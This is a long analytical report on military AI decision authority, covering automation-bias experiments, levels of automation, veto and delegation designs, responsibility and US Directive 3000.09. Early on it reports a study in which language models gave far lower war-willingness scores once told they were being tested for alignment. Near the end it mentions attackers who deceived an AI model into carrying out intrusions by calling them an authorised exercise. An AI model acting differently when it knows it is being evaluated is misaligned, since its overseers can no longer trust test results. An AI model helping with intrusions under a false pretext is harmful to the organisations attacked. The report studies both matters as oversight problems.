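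*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the actions of eight models in a crisis game over Greenland with how states behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This is better than no human baseline, but the historical leaders faced different disputes with real consequences, so the paper does not compare people and machines on the same task.

Even a model's answers in a well-designed test may not predict what it would do in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, economic cost, and civilian and military casualties. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the ordinary prompt and ten times after being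 told that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

That sentence reduced the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war. Scores fell by between 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which dropped almost to zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 once it was added. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall.

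Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and the scenarios described each factor only as "low" or "high", far less than a real leader would know. But if one sentence can change both a model's answer and its apparent reasons, a low score in a safety test is weak evidence that the model would be cautious in a real crisis. Tests of soldiers have a similar weakness, because people also behave differently when they know someone is watching.

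### Decisions that should stay human at any error rate

Even if fair tests eventually showed that machines make fewer mistakes than humans, some people would still object to letting them decide whom to kill. They think such a decision should belong to someone who can recognise the victim as a person and choose mercy. A program that matches a driver to a profile does neither, however accurate the match. Similarly, a lower rate of wrongful convictions might not persuade everyone to replace judges and juries with software.

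Supporters of automation can reply that much of the killing in war already fails this standard. A gunner who fires at coordinates twenty kilometres away, for example, does not recognise anyone as a person. The comparison with a court is also imperfect, because a defendant gets a hearing, while the driver of a suspicious vehicle usually gets none from either a soldier or a machine. Most importantly, the error rate matters more to the people at risk than whether a person made the mistake. In the vehicle example, requiring human decisions would wrongly flag 45 more harmless vehicles in every 1,000.

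This reply does not defeat the objection, because a critic can find artillery troubling too, or hold that it matters whether a person chose the particular target. *Robots and Respect*, which examines the ethics of conduct in war, accepts that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but concludes that it is strong enough to support a ban.

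If the objection is absolute, no difference in error rates could justify letting a machine decide, and its proponents must accept any number of additional deaths. Most people would probably give human decision-making some value and weigh it against the lives a machine could save. They might insist on a human decision when the error rates are close, but not when the machine is ten times as accurate. The objection also has little force when the target is an incoming missile with nobody on board.

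Accountability is another reason to leave decisions about starting a war or using nuclear weapons to humans. Citizens may reasonably want these decisions made by leaders they can question and remove, whatever a machine would recommend. Supporters of automation would also find it much harder to counter with error rates, because these decisions are so rare that nobody can measure how often people or machines get them right.

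## Experiments on how people use machine advice

An officer who accepts all of a machine's recommendations adds nothing to its accuracy, and one who rejects them all gets no benefit from it. Incidents such as the Vincennes shootdown show that crews can make either mistake, but not how often they do. Experiments can measure how often each occurs because the researchers know which advice was right.

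### Omission, commission and accuracy

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by firing on an airliner that the screen labels hostile. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, for example by overlooking a missile launcher that the software did not mark.

Heavy reliance on a machine is not always a bias. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from American aircraft carriers. Their manual tells them to stay "out of the loop" during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

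More reliable machines can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that people who check an accurate system rarely find mistakes, so they may reasonably doubt that checking is worth the effort. Someone who checks 100 answers will find about five mistakes if the system is wrong once in 20 answers, but will probably find none if it is wrong once in 1,000. The more accurate system may still lead to fewer mistakes overall.

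In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe two other reasons for deferring to a machine, which are that it saves mental effort and can spare people some of the guilt if the decision turns out badly. Deference can also affect a whole team. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a study of flight crews who received incorrect automated cues. These crews made the wrong choice more often than crews using a paper checklist, and they talked less before acting, which can make a second crew member a weaker safeguard.

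### The aircraft test

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

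In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people who knew a little about AI would rely on it most, because beginners tend to overestimate their understanding. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single index. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those at the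 top.

This pattern fits the prediction, but switching is not the same as over-reliance. Some of the advice was right, so a person who rarely switches may be discerning or just stubborn. The share of switches that corrected a mistake is better evidence. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn found that this share was about 50 per cent for those with little AI background and nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. The estimates for the top of the index depend on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

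People's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched about 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25 per cent of the time.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person did ten trials. The researchers saw reasons to expect the cadets to rely on AI either more or less than the comparison group. Officers under pressure to decide quickly might rely on software, but cadets study AI and know they may have to use it in combat.

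| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after advice (paper's tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer after advice (paper's text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| – adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| – adviser described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| – AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| – human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
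| Followed wrong AI advice, when the advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper does not explain why its tables and text give different switching rates. The tables are the better guide to the overall rate, because their 23 per cent for the public matches the larger survey. The text gives lower rates than the tables, and only the text breaks them down by type of adviser. In both, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public.

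Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Neither group distinguished much between AI and human advisers. In this test, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, although the cadets' response to it seems sensible. Outside the laboratory, such a description would help only if it were honest and the tests resembled the conditions in which officers used the system.

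Kahn and colleagues measured harmful reliance in the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which this mistake was impossible because the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the modelled rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. The margins of error do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

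The paper also concludes that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they followed incorrect advice, but its figures probably exaggerate this. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier trials, and about 44 per cent of trials came with AI advice, so about 519 of the easier ones should have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected correct advice. That would explain why cadets appear to have rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten.

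If so, the similar rates for cadets and the public may hide a difference. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent, so the measure would count more of the cadets' correct first answers as rejections. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers.

It is unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training in AI as reasons, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, were more likely to find it exciting, and were less likely to think it more accurate than people. But among all participants, neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that learning about AI is enough to protect people. The kind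 of person who applies to West Point, or how seriously cadets take a military test, might also explain the result.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 45 per cent of the cadets invited completed the survey, and they were students, not experienced officers. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots came into wide use. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but people's willingness to believe an AI may have changed. The rounds were short, but nobody was exhausted, in danger or about to kill anyone.

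The design may also understate automation bias. Wrong advice was common and there were only ten trials, so people had little chance to become used to a system that was nearly always right. The experiment could not detect errors of omission. It also tested people alone, whereas a headquarters might order its staff to trust a system more than they should. Kahn and colleagues note that such an order could cause harm even if no individual was biased.

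### Targeting and shooting decisions

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, used tasks closer to combat. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming it without testing for it. He also urges caution about relying on a single study.

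This is stronger evidence about soldiers than the aircraft test, but it seems at odds with reports that Israeli personnel often approved Lavender's targets with little checking. Both could be accurate, because people who know researchers are studying their decisions may take more care than reviewers with a long list of names to get through. The comparison also shows only which source participants preferred. If they approved 80 per cent of strikes based on officers' information and 70 per cent of those based on the system's, they would appear averse to the algorithm even if they should have approved only half of each. Preferring the officers is a mistake only if the system is at least as reliable as they are.

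In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied 81 trainee officers in Australia. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. The trainees watched 12 video clips in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

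The labels had no statistically significant effect. In clear footage, trainees made the correct decision about 79 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78 per cent with none and 76 per cent with wrong ones. The researchers then blurred the footage for a second group, expecting people who could see less to rely more on the labels. The researchers again found no significant effect, but this group had only 27 people, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

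Help could have improved the trainees' decisions. In one scene, the stranger held either a rifle or an unusually shaped camera, which was one of the harmless objects. The researchers estimate from their model that, in the clear version of this scene, trainees decided correctly 94 per cent of the time when the stranger had the rifle. When it was the camera, they were correct only 32 per cent of the time, so they usually shot. They also tended to be confident even when they were wrong.

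Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees may have ignored the labels because the briefing warned that some could be wrong, or because people trust their own eyes more than unfamiliar technology. The second explanation would limit how far the result applies, because a gunner can look at the object in a stranger's hand, while someone reviewing Lavender's suspects has much less to check the system's answer against.

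### What senior officers say they trust

Trusting a system is different from using its advice, but trust may affect which systems people are willing to use. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. The officers read descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a major war and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the system's precision, its autonomy, the number of civilian deaths and who regulated it.

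On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust rose from 0.59 for the least precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. It was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with people. Officers trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. Trust fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest. International regulation raised trust, but whether China or Russia used the same technology made no clear difference.

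One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier summary, reported that service members questioned the merits of working with machines. The average ratings in the later article are more favourable, with most above the midpoint of the scale.

Lushenko acknowledges that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The survey also does not show how carefully the officers would check a system they trusted. Their preference for precision is reasonable, but people may stop checking a system when it is very accurate.

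### Remedies

A good remedy helps people tell right advice from wrong. Making them more sceptical of all advice can do more harm than good. Suppose a system disagrees with an officer 100 times and is right 80 times. An officer who always follows the system makes 20 mistakes. If training in scepticism leads the officer to follow a random half of its recommendations, the officer will follow 10 wrong ones and reject 40 right ones, making 50 mistakes. An officer who checks the evidence might follow 72 of the right recommendations and only 5 of the wrong ones, making 13 mistakes.

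One possible remedy is for people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Everyone in the aircraft tests did this, so measuring how much it helped would require a second group, chosen at random, who saw the advice before answering. Recording a judgement first was not enough, because the young members of the public still followed wrong AI advice about 18 per cent of the time. The effect of the warning about wrong labels in the Australian experiment cannot be measured either, because all the trainees heard it.

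The aircraft tests measured the effect of telling people how well tested an adviser was. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points. Among cadets, switching rose from 4.6 to 8.5 per cent for AI and human advisers combined. Such descriptions can change how much some people rely on advice, but these figures do not show that those people made better decisions.

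Giving people more information had a larger effect in the Israeli experiment, where it eliminated the gap between participants' approval of strikes based on human intelligence and strikes based on AI intelligence. Shereshevsky does not say how large the gap had been. According to the study's abstract, explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. That is encouraging, but closing the gap is an improvement only if the system deserves as much trust as the officers.

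Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can instead increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An officer may therefore learn more from a link to the original image than from a fluent paragraph about why the system is right.

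The case for training depends mostly on the West Point comparison. If training caused the whole difference between cadets and the public, it more than halved the rate at which people followed wrong advice, from about 18 to 8 per cent. But the researchers did not assign people to West Point at random. A better test would be to give a randomly chosen half of a group of officers a course on the weaknesses of AI, then compare how well the two halves distinguish right advice from wrong.

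## Ways to divide authority between commander and machine

An officer trained to tell good advice from bad still needs the authority and time to reject bad advice. Both depend on how a force divides each decision between people and machines. The usual labels describe that division by whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that this position matters less than how, and how much, people keep control of the process.

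### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing tasks between people and computers comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways to operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their original table ran to three pages, but most later writers use a condensed list of ten levels:

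1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, then informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, then informs the person only if it decides to.
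10. It decides everything and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Decision support covers levels 2 to 4. A human in the loop corresponds to level 5, and a human on the loop to level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns after the machine has acted, which may prevent the next mistake but comes too late to stop a missile already launched.

A single level is too crude to describe most military systems. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level. An air-defence battery might track aircraft at level 10 and label them at level 7, yet suggest a target at level 4 and fire at level 5. Calling the whole battery "level 5" would hide the fact that nobody checks the labels.

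More help with a decision can make people perform worse. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, describes an experiment in which twelve students and military personnel each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. One version of the software recommended schedule changes to relieve busy periods. Participants who used it fixated on perfecting the whole schedule, although its recommendations dealt with only one conflict at a time.

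### Approving each action

When a force requires approval for each action, the machine proposes an attack and waits for an officer to decide. The officer needs time, a working communications link, evidence beyond the machine's own summary and real freedom to refuse.

This design often fails because there are too many requests. If software proposes 30 attacks an hour and a proper review takes three minutes, one officer can review only 20 an hour, and the backlog reaches 60 after a six-hour shift. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people under this pressure will bundle decisions, defer too much to recommendations and change settings without permission. The prediction fits McChrystal's account of approving strikes in Iraq. In a scenario in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an officer authorises a strike and the system records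 her approval, although she was in the loop "in name only".

Annett and James Giordano argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that final approval comes too late even when the officer has time to consider the decision, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets, leaving few real choices. The officer can still refuse a bad strike, which is valuable, but can't choose an option that the software has already discarded.

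Approval is also useful as a trial stage. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, would make approval mandatory in testing, training and early use, with a period of supervision before any move to greater autonomy. The approval records would show how often officers refused. A low refusal rate could mean that the system is accurate or that officers have stopped checking, so the force would also need to check which proposals were right.

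### Supervising with a veto

Under a veto, the machine chooses the target and when to attack, and a supervisor has a limited time to cancel. This lets one person supervise more engagements, but that person has to notice a mistake and stop the attack in time.

Suppose a supervisor notices 70 per cent of wrong engagements and vetoes 60 per cent of those in time. Out of 100 wrong engagements, the supervisor stops 42. The other 58 go ahead, 30 because the supervisor never noticed the mistake and 28 because the veto came too late. The table shows how some hypothetical improvements would change the result.

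| Change | Noticed | Stopped in time, of those noticed | Stopped overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Training in how the system fails | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| A simpler way to cancel | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| A longer window | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| All three | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Training mainly helps people notice mistakes. Interface design can help them notice a mistake or respond to it. A screen that showed the airliner climbing might have helped the Vincennes crew notice their error, and a single cancel button saves time once somebody has noticed. A longer window mostly gives people more time to act, and some will also use it to look again, but it does little if the screen never shows any sign of the mistake.

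If the same supervisor had to approve each engagement, they would stop all 70 of the mistakes they noticed, because the machine would wait for their decision. But correct engagements would be delayed too, which could be fatal if the target were an incoming missile.

Supervisors can also veto correct engagements. Suppose 20 of 1,000 engagements are wrong and the supervisor stops about eight of them. If the supervisor also cancels 2 per cent of the 980 correct ones, about 20 of the 28 vetoes are mistakes. Supervision may still be worthwhile if a wrong attack does much more harm than a missed target.

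Cummings and Mitchell also tested a version of their software that armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the participant vetoed it. Warnings appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. This version performed best on several measures, but participants showed signs of automation bias. The experiment had twelve participants with at most two hours' training, so it can't provide realistic percentages for the table.

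*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could obtain waivers, and some time-critical defences would be exempt. A legal minimum would stop forces from shortening the window to nothing. But if cancelling takes two seconds, the supervisor has only three to understand the situation, and Cummings and Mitchell found automation bias with windows up to six times as long.

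Supervisors also have to judge when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, asked working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers to resolve simulated incidents in a future system where aircraft chose their own routes and controllers dealt only with exceptions. Intervening early was hard to justify and added to the controllers' workload, but intervening late meant taking over a situation that might already be deteriorating. Automatic alerts did not solve the problem, because designers typically set the threshold so that alerts came too early or too late.

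Dekker and Woods also distinguish an anomaly from an exception. An aircraft on an odd course is an anomaly, but it is an exception that the controller needs to act on only if the crew are not handling it well. A weapon's supervisor likewise has to know what the system is about to do with an unusual radar track, and may hesitate without that knowledge. A 1976 report on automated steel plants found that supervisors often let problems grow because they did not know whether stepping in would interfere with the automatic correction.

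### Delegating in advance

A commander can make the decision before the machine starts and limit the area, time, type of target and amount of force. For example, the commander might authorise drones to attack air-defence radars inside a ten-kilometre square for two hours, with no more than four weapons. The software then chooses which radars to attack and when. S. Kate Devitt (2023) calls such instructions "advance control directives", after the directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Devitt proposes them for operations that happen too fast for people to authorise in real time, and for very slow ones.

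Each limit guards against a different danger. A limit on area keeps the drones away from places the commander has not examined, and a limit on target type rules out attacks on people or lorries. A limit on the number of weapons caps the damage from a software fault that all the drones share.

The time limit matters because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each hour that civilians will move in beside a radar. The chance that they have done so is about 4 per cent after two hours and about 38 per cent after 24 hours. Advance delegation therefore works best at sea or in an empty desert, for short periods, against objects that are hard to mistake.

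Software can enforce a boundary on a map much more easily than an instruction to avoid excessive harm to civilians. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* describes missile defences that can fire without human input once every subsystem shows a "go" signal, and warns about circumstances that the preset conditions do not cover. A series of permitted actions can also do harm that none would do alone. Separate attacks on a power line, a road and a pumping station might each stay within the limits but together leave a town without water.

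Annett and Giordano want to build much more of the commander's intent into the software. They borrow an idea from signal processing, treating lasting aims as low frequencies and quick reactions as high ones, then applying a weighting function to strengthen or weaken each. So far this is more of an analogy than a design, because they do not explain how an engineer would assign a frequency to a decision such as whether to bomb a bridge.

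### Changing authority with risk or lost communications

Authority can also shift during an operation. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy and proposes adjusting the level to the mission. High-risk operations would involve people more deeply, while urgent ones could rely more on machines, with safeguards. The proposal doesn't make clear how much authority the machine should have when a decision is both risky and urgent, as when a ship near an airline route detects what may be a missile.

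Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, divides authority according to what an action could damage and whether anyone could reverse it. A drone might move or collect more sensor data on its own, but a person would have to authorise a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. The system would also hand the decision to a person if confidence in its data fell. This is clearer, but people write the switching rules and software usually has to detect when they apply. If the software underestimates the danger to civilians, it will make a decision that it should have handed to a person.

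People must also know whether they or the machine are in charge. The Patriot crew that shot down an American jet in 2003 did not realise that making the launchers ready would let the system fire. Sudden handovers from machine to person are also dangerous, because the person may have only seconds to understand a problem the machine could not solve. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a proposal for air traffic management, is meant to reduce such surprises by varying when information appears to suit the situation but keeping the level of detail constant, so that controllers know what to expect.

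Deciding what a weapon should do when it loses communications is harder. Oktenli would have it abort a high-stakes action if authorisation did not arrive in time, but an enemy could then disable the weapon by jamming its link. If the weapon instead gained more freedom when it lost contact, the enemy could remove human control by jamming, perhaps when civilians were nearby.

### Meaningful human command

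Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", which would give the machine more freedom. The commander would state the purpose and limits of a mission, and the machine would choose how to carry it out, as a subordinate does under mission command. Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision depends on communication links an enemy can jam and loses much of the speed that makes autonomy useful.

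They illustrate the idea with a fictional medical evacuation. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences make a helicopter too dangerous. The commander gives spoken orders to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes and estimates the risks of each. The commander chooses one partly hidden by trees, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

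The vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, an increase within its authority. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to consult the commander, but the message does not get through at first, so it takes the detour without a reply. The commander receives the message during the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches hospital.

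The story explains the proposal well, but it is not evidence that such a vehicle would work, because Hepworth and colleagues wrote the successful ending. Stopping at the tree might have killed the soldier, so continuing was reasonable. The story leaves out the hardest case, in which a weapon exceeds its limits and makes an attack that later approval cannot undo. The default after losing contact should therefore depend on which mistake would do more irreversible harm. An attack drone can usually abort, while a battery protecting a city from missiles may need to keep firing. Commanders would also have to distinguish absolute limits from preferences that the machine may override.

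Hepworth and colleagues use the vignette to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of whether machines can meet the principles of mission command. They keep Bunker's "no" for mutual trust and "yes" for accepting risk, but change the four mixed answers to "yes":

| Principle | Why they now answer "yes" |
|---|---|
| Shared understanding | The machine can build a working model of the mission, though it does not understand it as a person would |
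| Commander's intent | The intent gives the machine goals and limits to plan within |
| Mission orders | The orders set the goal and leave the method open |
| Disciplined initiative | The vehicle worked out a detour that nobody had specifically programmed |

The new answers seem too confident, because they rest partly on a story in which the vehicle has the abilities in question. Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured machines' understanding in such teams, so a "yes" for shared understanding is hard to test.

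### Is a machine like a trusted subordinate?

A commander can know more about a machine's reliability than about a lieutenant's, because nobody can test a lieutenant as thoroughly as engineers can test software. They can run the same software through hundreds of trials, and a result for one copy is evidence about the others. If a vehicle completes 300 independent evacuations without failing, they can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent in similar conditions. But a supplier's update may change how the software behaves, which would make the old results less useful.

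People's trust in each other also depends on more than a record of success. Officers who have trained together can often guess where a colleague will go wrong, and a lieutenant may realise that the orders no longer make sense and stop. Software can fail in ways that people find strange. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant everywhere. Soldiers might mistake this for loyalty, but the vehicle does it because a quirk in its training makes it favour familiar data.

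Comparing a machine to a subordinate helps a commander set its purpose, limits and conditions for reporting back, but it is a poor reason to let a weapon depart from its orders. Commanders sometimes forgive officers for doing so because they trust the officers' judgement in unforeseen situations, where a machine's test record is least informative.

### Separating analysis from authorisation

Some proposals would let AI do most of the work of finding targets but not start an attack. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes placing commercial models in a layer that produces only summaries, warnings and options. Separate state-owned layers would check these against the state's rules and send doubtful cases to more senior people. Only an authorised person or institution could turn the result into an operational decision. The state could also replace a model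 without changing the approval rules, which would reduce a supplier's power to impose its own limits.

Oktenli adds a technical lock, concluding that the final check on permission should sit outside the AI model, perhaps in hardware, so that deceiving the model can't bypass it. This conclusion draws on a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers got an AI model to do most of the work of breaking into about 30 organisations by telling it that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise.

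A lock of this kind can stop an unauthorised attack, but it can't detect a mistake in an authorised one. In the Minab strike, a person probably gave the final approval, but the missiles hit a school. Separation protects against bad targets only if the people who authorise attacks have their own evidence. Suppose 5 per cent of proposed targets are wrong. If reviewers see only the model's file and catch a fifth of the mistakes, 4 per cent of the original proposals still lead to wrong attacks. If they also have recent images from another source and catch four-fifths, the figure falls to 1 per cent.

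### Who is responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if a truly autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have warned that they could not predict everything it would do. The commander did not choose the target, and the orders did not determine what the weapon did. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Others call this problem the responsibility gap. Sparrow thought that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

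The main reply is that commanders are responsible for what they deploy. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a weapon's use always follows from a chain of human decisions, so responsibility never disappears. If a commander knows that a weapon picks the wrong target once in 20 attacks in towns and sends it into a town anyway, the commander is to blame for taking that risk, even without having chosen the particular victim.

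This reply closes much of the gap, but not all of it. As with Santoro's proposal, the weapon can still kill a family even if everyone takes reasonable precautions. The commander can be accountable in the sense of having to explain and correct what happened, but it would be unfair to punish someone who did nothing wrong. The same is true when a well-made shell has a hidden fault, and armed forces have long accepted that. But autonomous weapons could make such cases more common, and could involve so many people, each contributing a little, that it becomes hard to say how much blame each deserves.

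How a force divides authority affects who should be blamed for mistakes. An officer who approves an attack has made a decision, but superiors who allowed only 20 seconds for it deserve much of the blame. A supervisor with a veto may be at fault for missing an obvious mistake, but not for one there was too little time to stop. If a commander delegated authority in advance, investigators would examine the roles of that commander, who set the limits, and the engineers who tested whether the machine would keep to them. If authority changes during an operation, investigators need a record of who held it at each moment and whether that person knew.

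## United States doctrine and law

Under American policy, commanders remain responsible for attacks whatever weapons they use, but Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main text on human and automated decision authority, does not require a person to approve each attack. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered a rewrite, and Congress began to consider turning parts of the directive into law.

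### What the directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. The weapon may still find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot. A whole type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, is too broad to count as a specific group. If a commander sends drones to attack any air-defence radar in a ten-kilometre square, the drones are therefore autonomous weapons, even if the commander limits them tightly in other ways.

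The boundary is not always clear. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. They are arguably still the tanks the commander chose, but the drones would have to decide which tanks in the area belonged to the formation, which the commander never did.

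An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

| Weapon | Senior review |
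|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, such as a missile that homes in on a tank the operator chose | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending a staffed base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or other equipment | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending deployed drones or uncrewed vessels against equipment | No |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment, such as microwaves that stall an engine | No |
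| Any other autonomous weapon, including a supervised one used to attack | Yes |

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 exempts some defensive autonomous weapons from senior review. The exemptions make sense where nobody has time to approve each shot, but they probably cover air-defence batteries such as Patriot, which killed three coalition airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

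The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This rule is harder to apply to a drone whose developers retrain its model every month than to a missile whose software changes every few years, because somebody has to decide when a series of small changes has become substantial.

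The testing rules address several faults that contributed to past accidents. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changing the software. If the weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request more input from an operator. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. The Patriot crew who made their launchers ready in 2003 lacked this information and did not know that the system would then fire.

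The directive requires developers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon effective. It sets no maximum error rate and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

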